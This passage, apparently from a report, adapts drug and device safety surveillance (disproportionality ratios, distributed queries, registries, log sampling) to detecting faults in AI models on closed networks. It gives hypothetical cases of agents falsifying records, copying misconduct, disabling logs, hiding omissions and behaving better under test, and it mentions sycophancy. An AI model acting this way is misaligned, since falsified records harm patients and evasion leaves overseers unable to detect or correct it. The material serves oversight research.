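If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, FDA's data files contain four records of it. Before publishing the files, FDA must remove the identities of the hospital and the people who reported the event, which makes it hard for outsiders to match the records. Duplicates can greatly inflate a count. Ren and colleagues found 686 relevant safety notices about AI devices, but only 179 remained after they removed duplicates.

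Under the scheme by Sidhu and colleagues, the organisation that receives an initial report assigns it a number, and later reports about the incident include that number. This links one reporter's updates, but the hospital and WardNote's supplier could each file an initial report about the same event and receive different numbers. The hospital could prevent this by creating a random number when staff first notice the event and asking everyone who passes on the report to copy it. The number should not be a hash of the patient's record number, because someone could hash every possible record number and find the match.

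The opposite mistake is to count many events as one. MAUDE accepts summary reports and has a field for the number of events in each, so an analyst who counts only records will undercount events. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether repeated failures of one model are one incident or many. A practical rule for a developer would be to keep one record for each combination of behaviour, site and model version, and to note the number of events in it. Nine missing warnings at one hospital would then count as nine events from one source.

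### Missing exposure data

Even with a perfect count of events, calculating a rate requires knowing how often the model was used. If one hospital finds six missing warnings in 60,000 summaries and another finds two in 4,000, the second has fewer events but five times the rate. MAUDE does not record how often people use each device, and FDA warns against using its reports to calculate rates or compare devices. Babic and colleagues make the same point about the two products that dominate their data, whose manufacturers may report problems more diligently.

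Exposure should be easier to measure for AI than for most devices, because the server that runs the model can count its outputs automatically. Each site could send the developer a monthly total for every model version and task, separately from any incident reports. The totals must include months and sites without incidents, or the developer will overestimate the incident rate. If a military command can say only that its model produced between 10,000 and 100,000 summaries, the rate will be uncertain by a factor of ten.

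The total must also include only cases where the failure could have occurred. A model can omit an allergy warning only when the patient has an allergy. If one patient in ten has an allergy, dividing the number of missing warnings by the number of all summaries makes the problem look ten times rarer than it is among those patients.

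## Statistical detection of signals in report databases

Without exposure data, an analyst cannot calculate how often a product causes harm. Drug regulators work around this by comparing reports with other reports. Similarly, if false entries in medical records make up a much larger share of the reports about one AI model than of the reports about other models, that model may be especially prone to writing them. This pattern is called disproportionality, and a computer can search for it in a database too large for anyone to read in full. The World Health Organization's database of drug reports, for example, gained more than 2.7 million reports in 2019, according to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*.

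### From a table of counts to a ratio

Suppose a national database holds 3,240 reports about AI models in hospitals, and 240 of them concern Larch, the fictional open-weight model. Twelve of the 240 describe a false record entry, such as a penicillin allergy that the patient does not have. The other 3,000 reports concern other models, and 30 of those describe a false entry. Every report belongs in one of four cells:

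| | False record entry | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | *a* = 12 | *b* = 228 | 240 |
| All other models | *c* = 30 | *d* = 2,970 | 3,000 |
| Total | 42 | 3,198 | 3,240 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the reports about Larch by its share of the reports about other models:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (12 / 240) / (30 / 3,000) = 5.0

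The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. Larch has 12 reports of false entries for every 228 reports of anything else, and the other models have 30 for every 2,970:

ROR = (*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*) = (12 / 228) / (30 / 2,970) = 5.2

The two results are close because false entries make up a small share of the reports in both groups.

Two other common measures start from an expected count. False entries account for 42 of all 3,240 reports, or 1.3%. If Larch were no different from the database as a whole, 1.3% of its 240 reports would describe them:

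*E* = 240 × 42 / 3,240 = 3.1

Larch has 12 such reports, almost four times as many as expected.

### Why analysts shrink small counts

The ratio of observed to expected reports can be very large even when there are very few reports. Suppose an analyst expects 0.01 reports of a rare event for some model, and one arrives. The observed count is 100 times the expected count, but a single coincidence or coding mistake could explain it. A database with thousands of combinations of model and event will contain many such cases, and sorting by ratio would put them at the top of the list.

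Analysts therefore pull ratios based on small counts towards 1, an adjustment they call shrinkage. A simple method, which *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors* applies to a class of diabetes drugs, adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count. The lone report then gives a ratio of 1.5 / 0.51, or about 3, instead of 100. If 100 reports had arrived when the analyst expected one, the ratio would still be 67, because adding 0.5 makes little difference to a large count.

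The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of this adjusted ratio. An IC of 0 means that the count matches expectation, and each additional point means a doubling. For Larch,

IC = log<sub>2</sub>[(12 + 0.5) / (3.1 + 0.5)] = 1.8

Analysts look mainly at the lower end of its 95% interval, which they approximate as

IC<sub>025</sub> = IC − 3.3 × (*a* + 0.5)<sup>−1/2</sup> − 2 × (*a* + 0.5)<sup>−3/2</sup>

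The two subtracted terms get smaller as reports accumulate. For Larch's 12 reports, the lower limit is 0.8, which is above 0, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. For the single report, the lower limit is −2.2.

The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) shrinks the ratio of observed to expected reports by an amount estimated from the whole database. The analyst assumes that every combination of product and event has a true ratio, and that the number of reports varies randomly around that ratio times the expected count. The analyst then estimates the distribution of true ratios across the database as a mixture of two gamma distributions. Bayes' theorem combines this distribution with the count for one combination, and the EBGM is the geometric mean of the resulting distribution. If most ratios in the database are near 1, a combination needs many reports for its EBGM to move far from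 1.

Four cells are not enough to calculate the EBGM for Larch, because it also depends on all the other combinations. A simplified version that uses a single gamma distribution with both parameters set to 0.5 gives 3.3, with a lower limit of 2.02.

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, list the thresholds that analysts use most often:

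| Measure | Result for Larch | Lower limit | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 5.0 | 2.6 | PRR of at least 2, chi-square of at least 4, and at least 3 reports |
| ROR | 5.2 | 2.6 | Lower limit above 1, and at least 3 reports |
| IC | 1.8 | 0.8 | Lower limit above 0 |
| EBGM (simplified) | 3.3 | 2.02 | Lower limit of at least 2 |

Chi-square, which grows as chance becomes a less plausible explanation, is about 25 for Larch. Larch crosses all four thresholds, the last only narrowly. The four results are on different scales, so an IC of 1.8 is not a weaker finding than a PRR of 5.0.

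The thresholds are conventions, and analysts change them to suit their purpose. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* required a PRR and an ROR of at least 3, and kept only signals that appeared in two databases. Stricter rules reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real problems. Three reports against an expected 0.3 would barely cross the IC's threshold, and two against an expected 0.2 would not, although both counts are ten times the expected number.

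### How publicity hides or creates a signal

Suppose a newspaper reveals that a rival model has been inventing allergies, and doctors who read the story send in 300 reports of false entries by that model. The comparison group grows to 3,300 reports, of which 330, or 10%, describe false entries. Larch still has 12 such reports out of 240, or 5%. Its PRR falls from 5.0 to 0.5 and its IC from 1.8 to −0.9, so the signal disappears even though Larch is no safer than before.

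Cutroneo and colleagues call this masking, or competition bias. An analyst can correct for it by repeating the calculation without the reports that may be hiding a signal. Here, removing the 300 publicised reports returns the ratio to 5.0. But the analyst has to suspect masking first, and needs reliable dates and model names to tell which reports to remove.

Publicity about Larch itself would have the opposite effect. If a story about Larch prompted 30 more reports of its false entries, 42 of its 270 reports would be about false entries, and its PRR would rise from 5.0 to 15.6 without any change in the model. Publicity can also affect similar products. After the maker of the cholesterol drug cerivastatin withdrew it, people reported more muscle breakdown with other drugs of the same class. Comparing the ratio before and after the publicity helps to reveal such effects. Cutroneo and colleagues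 add that recent studies have found these effects less important for signal detection than researchers once thought.

A ratio below 1 is therefore poor evidence of safety. It can mean that the model rarely produces the event, that its users seldom report it, or that a scandal about another developer's model has filled the comparison group with reports of the same event.

### Why a ratio is not a risk

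Each cell, like any raw count of reports, mixes the amount of use, the rate of events and the reporting fraction. The amount of use affects Larch's false entries and its other events equally, so it cancels out of the ROR. The reporting fraction also cancels if Larch's users are, say, half as likely as other users to report every kind of event. This is the great attraction of disproportionality for anyone who knows neither quantity. What remains is

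ROR = (Larch's rate of false entries / other models' rate) ÷ (Larch's rate of other events / other models' rate)

An ROR of about 5 could therefore mean that Larch produces false entries five times as often as other models, or that it produces every other problem one-fifth as often. Suppose Larch wrote 1.2 million notes, the other models wrote 3 million, and users reported every problem. Each group would then have one false entry per 100,000 notes, and Larch's ratio would be high only because its users had fewer other problems to report. Conversely, a model that produced every problem twice as often as other models would have a ratio of 1 for each.

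*Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* (Segar, Lambeth and colleagues, 2026) used keywords to classify 6,930 reports from MAUDE, the US database of medical device reports. The reports covered four catheter systems that treat an irregular heartbeat with electrical pulses. For the Farapulse system, 15.6% of the reports mentioned blood or fluid collecting around the heart. In a registry that followed 17,642 Farapulse patients, the most dangerous form of this complication occurred in 0.36% of procedures. The first figure is much higher because people file reports about procedures that went wrong.

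Strokes and similar events appeared in 40.2% of the reports about another of the systems, Varipulse, compared with 6.7% for the other three combined. That is a PRR of about 6, which is a good reason to investigate but does not show that Varipulse patients had six times the risk of stroke. The manufacturer had paused the device's American launch in January 2025 to investigate strokes, and the news may have made doctors more likely to report them. Segar and colleagues did not test for differences between the systems, because the systems had been on the market for different lengths of time and their makers may report differently.

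### Performance against known drug effects

Researchers can test a detection method on past reports by checking whether it flags the side effects that regulators now recognise. Sensitivity is the share of known effects that the method flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are known effects.

In the broadest comparison, the European research consortium PROTECT tested 15 detection rules, derived from five disproportionality methods, on 220 drugs in seven databases that belonged to companies, a national regulator and international bodies. No method was best everywhere. The threshold strongly affected performance, but the choice of statistic did not appreciably change the performance an analyst could achieve. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* recommends choosing whichever statistic is easiest to use and interpret, then setting the threshold according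 to how early the analyst wants to detect problems and how many flags the staff can investigate. Dividing reports by age and country improved performance. Precision fell as drugs spent longer on the market, presumably because fewer real effects remained to be discovered.

Other tests gave slightly different results. In the FDA's drug database, the common methods distinguished known effects from other events reasonably well, and did better when they corrected for masking and for other drugs the patients took. Some kinds of event were much easier to detect than others. In a separate comparison, an empirical Bayes method flagged 87% of a set of known signals with more than three reports each, on average 15.8 months before the responsible safety committee investigated them. *An evaluation of statistical approaches to postmarketing surveillance* used simulated reports, in which the real effects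 were known, and found that a likelihood ratio test beat the usual methods in almost every simulation. In *Safety Surveillance of Pneumococcal Vaccine Using Three Algorithms*, the EBGM raised the fewest signals, but there was no gold standard for deciding which signals were right.

These results are good evidence that disproportionality analysis finds some real effects early. They probably overstate how well it would find unknown effects, because doctors are more likely to report a reaction once they have heard of it. The 87% also excludes effects with three reports or fewer, and a closed network would usually produce no more than that.

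Nobody has a comparable list of known tendencies for AI models. A developer could start one with faults it has confirmed on its own service, where it can read the prompts and outputs. If version 1.1 of a model invents allergies there and version 1.2 does not, reports from hospitals should show the difference, and the developer could check whether they do.

Analysts who test many combinations at once will also find false signals. With 50 models and 30 kinds of event, there are 1,500 combinations. Even if no model differed from any other, about 38 of these would have a 95% interval entirely above 1 by chance. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug studies, most of which had not dealt adequately with this problem.

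### Misuse and the READUS-PV guideline

Public databases and free software have made disproportionality analyses easy to produce, and many published ones are misleading. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found that more than 66% over-interpreted their results, for example by claiming that a drug caused an event or by giving doctors unjustified advice. More than 75% left out details needed to repeat the analysis, such as the threshold or the comparison group. The paper gives pancreatitis with GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, as an example of an unjustified alarm.

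READUS-PV is a checklist for publishing disproportionality analyses. Thirty-four experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on 14 items for the article and four for its abstract. Researchers should explain why the analysis is needed, how they defined the cases and the comparison group, which biases they expected, and whether they read the individual reports. Under the guideline, "safety signal" means only evidence that suggests a new causal link or a new aspect of a known one. A ratio above a threshold is called a "signal of disproportionate reporting", which the experts considered of little value without a review of the cases behind it.

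The checklist can make a weak analysis easier to recognise, but it cannot improve the underlying reports. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* argues that the checklist's effect on false positives is speculative because nobody has tested it on real analyses. Some researchers follow it. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* re-examined the disputed question about pancreatitis in 2026 and included completed checklists and the analysis code.

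Reading the cases is the hardest requirement to meet for a model on a closed network. For Larch, an investigator would want to know whether the 12 false entries had anything in common, such as a scanned document that the model misread. The prompts and outputs needed to check this stay at the hospitals. An outside analyst can calculate the ratio from coded reports, but someone at each site has to review the cases.

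### Too few models and too much in common

The FDA's drug database held 18.3 million reports by late 2025, not counting 3.4 million duplicates that the GLP-1 researchers removed. The AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and Babic and colleagues linked fewer than a thousand MAUDE reports to AI devices. The invented database of 3,240 hospital reports is therefore larger than any that exists for AI.

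The number of reports could grow, but that would not remove other differences between AI models and drugs. A drug database contains thousands of chemically distinct products, so a fault in one hardly changes the background rate. Hospitals may get most of their AI tools from a few base models. Suppose a database covers ten note-writing tools with 300 reports each. Eight are built on the base model Larch, and 5% of their reports describe false entries, compared with 1% for the other two.

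An analyst who compares one Larch tool with the other nine tools will find 15 false entries out of 300, against 111 out of 2,700. The PRR is 1.2, too low to be a signal, because seven of the nine comparison tools have the same fault. If the analyst groups the tools by base model instead, the counts are 120 out of 2,400 for the Larch tools and 6 out of 600 for the others, and the PRR is 5.0.

Even after this regrouping, an analyst using the IC would miss the fault. Larch now supplies 80% of all the reports, so its own reports largely determine the expected count. The analyst would expect 101 false entries and find 120, and the lower limit of the IC would be just below 0. The EBGM has the same weakness. For a database with a few dominant models, the PRR and ROR are better choices because they compare each model only with the others.

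No measure that compares models with one another can reveal a fault they all share. If all developers reward summaries that doctors sign quickly, and every model learns to leave out allergy warnings, the warnings will be missing equally often from every model's summaries. Analysts would need to compare those summaries with notes that doctors wrote unaided.

Versions create the opposite difficulty, because a developer may replace a model several times a year, while a drug may keep the same formula for decades. Suppose Larch's 240 reports cover six versions, with 40 reports each, and only the newest has the fault. If false entries make up 5% of the newest version's reports and 1% of the rest, the newest version has two reports of false entries, fewer than the usual minimum of three. Pooling all six versions gives four such reports out of 240 and a PRR of 1.7, which could easily be due to chance.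 An analyst could compare each new version with the one before it, since the same hospitals often use both for the same work, but would still have to wait for enough reports. A closed site that keeps one version for years has an advantage because all its reports concern the same weights.

Differences in use can also make one model look worse than another. A model that hospitals install mainly in cancer wards will have more reports about dangerous drug combinations than one that writes letters to patients. Drug researchers call the equivalent problem confounding by indication and reduce it by comparing drugs for the same disease. Analysts of AI reports could similarly compare note-writing tools only with one another. They may also blame a model for errors made by software that hospitals usually install with it, such as a search program that retrieves the wrong patient's chart.

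Disproportionality works best for rare events that a drug is very likely to have caused. Regulators keep lists of "designated medical events", such as certain dangerous heart rhythms, that deserve particular attention. Disabling an audit log or falsifying a record would belong on a similar list for AI agents, and a developer should investigate every such report rather than wait for three. But a missing allergy warning, like a heart attack in an elderly patient, is common and has many possible causes, so reports alone are a poor way to tell whether a product has made it more frequent.

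### Events that spread between agents

The usual thresholds are based on the assumption that each report concerns a separate event. Two patients' reactions to a drug are normally independent, but AI agents that can read one another's work may copy it, including any misconduct.

Suppose the 12 false entries about Larch all came from one hospital, where one agent invented an allergy to complete a form and 11 others copied the method. If an analyst counts them as one outbreak, Larch has one false entry out of 229 reports, and the PRR falls from 5.0 to 0.4. If there were three outbreaks of four agents each, the PRR would be 1.3, which is also not a signal. Both calculations treat the 30 false entries by other models as separate events, an assumption the analyst would also have to check.

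The smaller ratio is a better guide to how often the behaviour starts, but it doesn't show how much damage can follow each time. A model that rarely invents an entry but whose agents readily copy one another may be more dangerous than one that invents entries slightly more often but whose agents rarely copy one another. The developer should therefore count both outbreaks and affected agents. It can do this if the logs record which agents could read one another's messages and when each agent first misbehaved.

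Clustering also makes an absence of reports less reassuring. By the rule of three, a developer that expects three independent reports has a 5% chance of receiving none. If it expects the same number of reports but they arrive in batches of ten, it expects 0.3 batches and has a 74% chance of receiving none.

### Methods proposed for AI reports

Several research groups have designed methods specifically for AI. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which people report problems with one named AI product, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain results lead to action. The paper contrasts this with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes each complaint to the bank concerned. Banks must respond, but no pattern across complaints automatically leads to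 action.

The administrator can be the developer, an outside body or the organisation that uses the product. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collected clinicians' comments on an AI scribe, together with the scribe's text and the clinicians' edits. Software grouped similar comments, and the researchers looked for errors that might endanger patients. Their example of a useful finding is that a scribe tends to make mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its clinicians and tell the supplier. This approach suits a hospital whose deployment the developer cannot observe, because the hospital can report the finding in one sentence without releasing sensitive text.

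Another version looks for a group of people who suffer more than their share of harm. It collects little more than the characteristics of those who report, then tests whether one group appears too often, given an assumption about how much reporting habits vary between groups. The test is sequential, so the administrator can check it after every report without increasing the overall chance of a false alarm. With ordinary tests, repeated checks do increase that chance. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years. Tests that reuse earlier reports overlap, so the figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. Active surveillance uses a different kind of sequential test, for sites that know their exposure.

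Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the reports are one-sided, since satisfied users have nothing to report, and that the method depends on a product having many users. They open with a case in which having many users helped. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse dangerous ideas, and withdrew it about a week later after users complained online. They suggest that likes and reposts worked as a crude form of aggregation. Analysts on a classified network cannot post screenshots, and a fault that affects forty of them will never attract that kind of attention.

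Mengesha and colleagues address the missing denominator. In their method, the analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares the trends. Direct measurements give the most confidence, followed by combinations of partial sources, then expert judgement. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

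They applied this to American users' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that the number of these conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harmful conversations therefore increased by about two-thirds, while their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%. A simulation that allowed for uncertainty gave a 59% probability that the number of conversations was rising while the harmful share fell, a 10% probability that the harmful share was not falling, and a 32% probability that the data were inconclusive.

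Almost all of these estimates rest on figures that OpenAI published about its own users, which the researchers extended to other companies' chatbots. No developer could publish such figures for a model it cannot observe. A hospital could produce better figures for itself by counting the notes on its server and checking a sample against patients' charts. Letting a developer decline to estimate is also valuable, because it prevents the developer from recording a network as safe when it has merely sent no reports.

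The method compares trends because a constant bias, such as a hospital always reporting one event in ten, cancels out between the two periods. The bias would not stay constant if a model learned to hide its conduct. If a new version omitted as many warnings as the old one but made the omissions harder to notice, reported harm would fall and the trend would look like an improvement.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow a different idea from epidemiology and divide the history of a type of incident into six phases. The phases run from no recorded occurrence, through rare cases and rapid expansion, to harm that is common or that safeguards have made rare again. They use a model to correct monthly incident counts for reporting delays, the amount of use and media attention, and then to look for changes of phase.

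California's rules on self-driving cars allow an unusually good test of the AI Incident Database, which relies on the news media. Companies must report every collision within ten days and publish the miles their cars drive. Researchers compared these mandatory reports with the database's entries from January 2019 to February 2025. The database contained no incidents in 54% of the months, while the state recorded at least one collision in every month. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12. When the researchers assigned a phase to each month in both series, the phases matched in only 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

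This is strong evidence against drawing conclusions about risk from media reports alone, even for cars that crash on public streets. Abraham and colleagues accept that and propose that experts should decide the phase, with the statistics as one input. Their demonstration is less convincing, because they already knew the history when they used the database to identify Waymo's first reported incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. They also assumed that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous, an assumption that a monitoring system should test when a developer releases a new version of a model.

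The methods need different data, and a closed site may have them without being able to share them:

| Method | Data it needs | Hospital with its own server | Classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disproportionality | Reports about several models, with consistent names and event codes | Can send coded reports or totals | A central office could compare commands; outsiders may not learn which models they use |
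| Aggregated individual reporting | Many reports about one product, and for some tests the make-up of its users | Can run the system itself and share the findings | Possible for a widely used tool, but not for a team of forty |
| Separate estimates of harm and exposure | Both quantities for two periods | Server counts and a sample of checked notes | The command could measure both; the developer would have neither |
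| Phase model | Years of incident counts, exposure, reporting delays and media attention | Too few incidents at one site | No public record, and media attention tells analysts little about secret events |

Sites that cannot share reports may still be able to share totals. Suppose the 3,240 reports came from six closed networks of equal size. Each would have two false entries among its 40 reports about Larch, and five among its 500 reports about other models. Two reports are too few to cross any usual threshold, so no network would detect a problem. If each network released only the four numbers in its table, the developer could add them up and recover the original PRR of 5.0. It should also keep the six tables separate, because a network that uses Larch more than the others do and also reports false entries unusually often could distort the total.

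## Surveillance that does not depend on reports

Active surveillance can find problems that nobody reports, but a closed site has to carry it out or let someone else in to do it. The site and the developer also have to agree on what information may leave. Medicine has long used three designs: hospitals with specially trained reporters, queries that run where the data are stored, and registries of outcomes. A fourth design, independent review of a sample of logs, suits AI particularly well because a server can record everything a model does.

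### Hospitals with trained reporters

The FDA launched the Medical Product Safety Network, or MedSun, in 2002. Hospitals were failing to report many device problems even when the law required it, so the agency worked closely with a few hundred hospitals. MedSun still relies on reports, but it assigns people to look for problems.

*Medical Product Safety Network (MedSun) Collaborates with Medical Product Users*, by Engleman, Rich and colleagues, describes how the network works. Each site appoints a small team, typically a risk manager and an engineer who looks after the equipment. The FDA trains the team, which teaches colleagues to recognise device problems and report them internally. The team forwards relevant cases through a secure website, and the FDA sends back what it has learned. Some sites also belong to subnetworks for areas such as intensive care for children. When one member reports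 something odd, the FDA can quickly ask the others whether they have seen it.

According to a privacy assessment by FDA (2025), a MedSun report contains the device's identifier or serial number, a description of the event and the reporter's contact details, and MedSun collects no patient information. However, FDA's *Adverse Event Program for Medical Devices* (2020) lists the patient's age and weight among the details requested on the form.

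By July 2007 MedSun had received 8,767 reports, which described 184 deaths and 5,312 cases of potential harm to patients. The reports had contributed to ten recalls and 39 other actions by manufacturers. In 2020 about 90% of reports were voluntary and covered events such as near misses. This is good evidence that trained staff who get responses to their reports will report problems even when the law does not require it. It does not show what share of problems they catch, because the FDA did not compare the reports with a more complete count. The agency estimated 18 reports per site a year, which seems low given how many medical devices a hospital uses.

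Laboratory staff usually told only the manufacturer about a faulty test, and they kept log books of those conversations. With one health system's permission, MedSun's laboratory subnetwork tried having a representative read the log books to look for problems the FDA should know about. An AI developer could similarly ask a hospital to search its IT help desk's records for complaints about the model.

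A developer could set up such a network with perhaps twenty hospitals, each with a trained pharmacist and a member of the IT department. But hospitals that volunteered would probably be more careful than others, and the network would miss a fault caused by a supplier's adapter if none of them used it.

### Queries that run where the data are

The FDA's Sentinel system monitors drugs and other medical products using insurance claims and health records. Insurers and healthcare organisations, known as data partners, keep these records behind their own firewalls, so the FDA does not hold the data. In October 2025 the system covered 138.7 million people whose records were still being updated (Sentinel Initiative, 2025).

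Each partner first converts its records to a common format, so that one program can run everywhere. The Sentinel Coordinating Center (2016) divides a query into six steps:

1. An analyst writes the query as a computer program and submits it.
2. The data partners download it.
3. Each partner reviews the program and runs it on its own records.
4. Each partner reviews the results.
5. The partners send the results back over a secure network.
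6. The coordinating centre combines them.

Usually only totals leave the site, but the Sentinel Initiative's *Sentinel System Principles and Policies* (2019) allows partners to send records about individuals, without names or other direct identifiers, when a question requires them. The FDA normally sees each partner's totals without learning which partner they came from. *Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons* suggests that leaving control with the data holders is probably why so many joined.

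A similar query could check for missing allergy warnings in summaries by Larch, the fictional open-weight model. For each version of the weights, the program would count the summaries of patients with a recorded allergy and how many of those omitted the allergy. A hospital would return two numbers per version, such as 200 and 10. On an air-gapped network, someone would have to carry the program in and the numbers out, and security staff would check both.

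The sites would first have to store their logs in the same format. The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* describes checks for missing values, contradictions between tables, and unexplained changes since the last update. The check for unexplained changes would be useful for AI logs, because a sudden drop in entries could mean that an agent had switched off logging.

Sentinel's record so far suggests that queries test suspicions better than they produce them. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) covers 2022 to 2024. Routine scans for unexpected side effects had produced two statistical alerts, and the FDA closed both after a preliminary review. There may be so few alerts partly because testing before approval was good, since the scans mostly found side effects already known from trials. The FDA also used Sentinel to evaluate 11 signals that had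 emerged after a drug's approval. One began with a published report of an infant who developed dangerously low blood sugar while taking nadolol, a beta-blocker. Sentinel's data on other children helped the FDA decide to change beta-blocker labels.

Some harms cannot be detected in the data. Leaving aside certain questions about pregnancy, the FDA judged Sentinel inadequate for 60 safety concerns because it lacked clinical details such as laboratory results, and for 43 because medical codes could not adequately identify the condition or other facts the study needed. Some concerns had both problems. AI logs contain far more detail than insurance claims, but analysts who query them will still find only what they thought to count.

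### How registries exposed a failing hip

An outcome registry records everyone who receives a treatment and what happens to them later. For artificial hips, the main outcome is revision, a second operation to replace or remove part of the implant. Surgeons record which implant they used and when they revise one, whether or not they suspect the implant was at fault.

Australia's joint replacement registry began collecting data in 1999 and covered the whole country by 2002. Every hospital that replaces joints contributes to it. The registry checks its entries against separate health department data, so it records almost every hip operation, according to *Outcome of primary resurfacing hip replacement*.

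In 2003 DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced the Articular Surface Replacement (ASR), an implant in which metal moved against metal. Wear released tiny metal particles that could inflame the surrounding tissue. According to *Framing the failure of medical implants*, the Australian registry reported high rates of revision surgery in 2007 and 2008, and a British registry did the same in 2009. *Living with a recalled implant* records that about 93,000 patients had received the ASR by the recall in August 2010.

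*Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* reports that in Australia, 10.9% of ASR hip resurfacing implants had needed revision five years after surgery (95% confidence interval 8.7–13.6%), compared with 4% of other resurfacing implants (3.7–4.5%). Chance cannot explain that gap. But a surgeon who had implanted twenty ASRs would have expected only about one more revision than with other implants, and could easily have put it down to bad luck.

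The registry could find the fault because it recorded the exact product. *Hip resurfacing arthroplasty* (Seppänen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2012) compared 4,401 resurfacings of all makes in Finland with 48,409 conventional hip replacements and found no significant difference in the overall risk of revision. An average like this can hide one bad design among several good ones. An AI registry would likewise need to record the fingerprint of the model's weights, not just a category such as "AI scribe".

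A registry needs more sensitive data than a Sentinel query, because it has to link each patient's treatment to a later outcome. It can also be slow. The first warning about the ASR came four years after its introduction, and a developer would probably have replaced an AI model several times in that period. Allergic reactions appear much sooner than worn hip implants, but most missing allergy warnings never cause a reaction, because another doctor checks the chart or the patient never receives the drug. A registry of reactions would therefore detect far fewer failures than a direct check of the summaries.

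### How one hospital audited a sepsis model

A single hospital can sometimes find a fault without a national system. Epic, a large American supplier of health record software, offered hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores for 27,697 patients with records of who had developed sepsis. The model caught 33% of cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites these figures as a reason for testing the model elsewhere.

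Epic's model missed two cases in three, and clinicians were unlikely to report those failures because they would not notice a missing alert. Wong and colleagues could find them because the hospital had kept both the scores and the patients' later diagnoses. They did not need Epic's help or access to the model's code.

The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of such models, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83, and Michigan measured 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three studies with 922,754 cases and arrived at 0.65, so Michigan's result was not unique to one hospital. But results varied widely, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation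 of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests that ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

Epic has since developed a second version, which hundreds of hospitals use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. This looks like a large improvement, although most alerts were still false and performance still varied between institutions. The researchers advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

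Sepsis eventually shows up in a patient's records, so the auditors could check each score against them. Similarly, a reviewer can check what a discharge summary says about allergies against the patient's chart. An intelligence summary may have no such record to check against, in which case a reviewer has to read the sources and judge what it should have included.

### A reviewer inside the site

In log sampling, software would select transcripts at random from the site's protected copy of its logs. A reviewer with permission to see the material would then read each prompt, output and action, along with any source documents. The reviewer could be a hospital auditor, an inspector general's employee or a security-cleared member of the developer's staff.

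The reviewer then writes a summary for the developer, such as "I reviewed 2,000 discharge summaries from Larch 1.1. Of the 200 that needed an allergy warning, ten omitted it. I found no altered records." A second person checks the summary for private or secret information before it goes to the developer.

The site can send the summary through a data diode, a device with a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, so that nothing can travel back. This would prevent the developer from altering or disabling the model, which was the government's main fear in the litigation over Claude. But secrets could still leak out through the diode. Classified networks generally use diodes to bring data in without letting any out, so an outward link would need special approval. For a short summary every three months, a printed page would work just as well.

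Random sampling also has an advantage over tests on the developer's own copy. A model may detect a test and behave better than usual, but it has no way to detect which of its ordinary transcripts someone will later read.

### How many transcripts to read

The rule of three also shows how large a sample has to be. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of uses, the chance that *n* randomly chosen transcripts contain no example is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when

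*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

The table assumes that reading a transcript takes five minutes and that the reviewer always recognises the behaviour.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Transcripts needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 uses | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 25,000 hours |

One person reading transcripts full-time would need about 14 years to find a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses. A more realistic sample of 1,000 transcripts would have about a 1% chance of including it.

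Automated monitors make the search manageable. With the error rates assumed earlier (80% of real cases caught, 1% of the rest wrongly flagged), a monitor would have to read about 374,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of flagging a real case, and would also raise about 3,700 false alarms. A person could check those in about 310 hours. At the $57.95 hourly wage the FDA used for MedSun's risk managers, the cost of human review would fall from about $1.4 million without a monitor to about $18,000, plus the cost of running the monitor.

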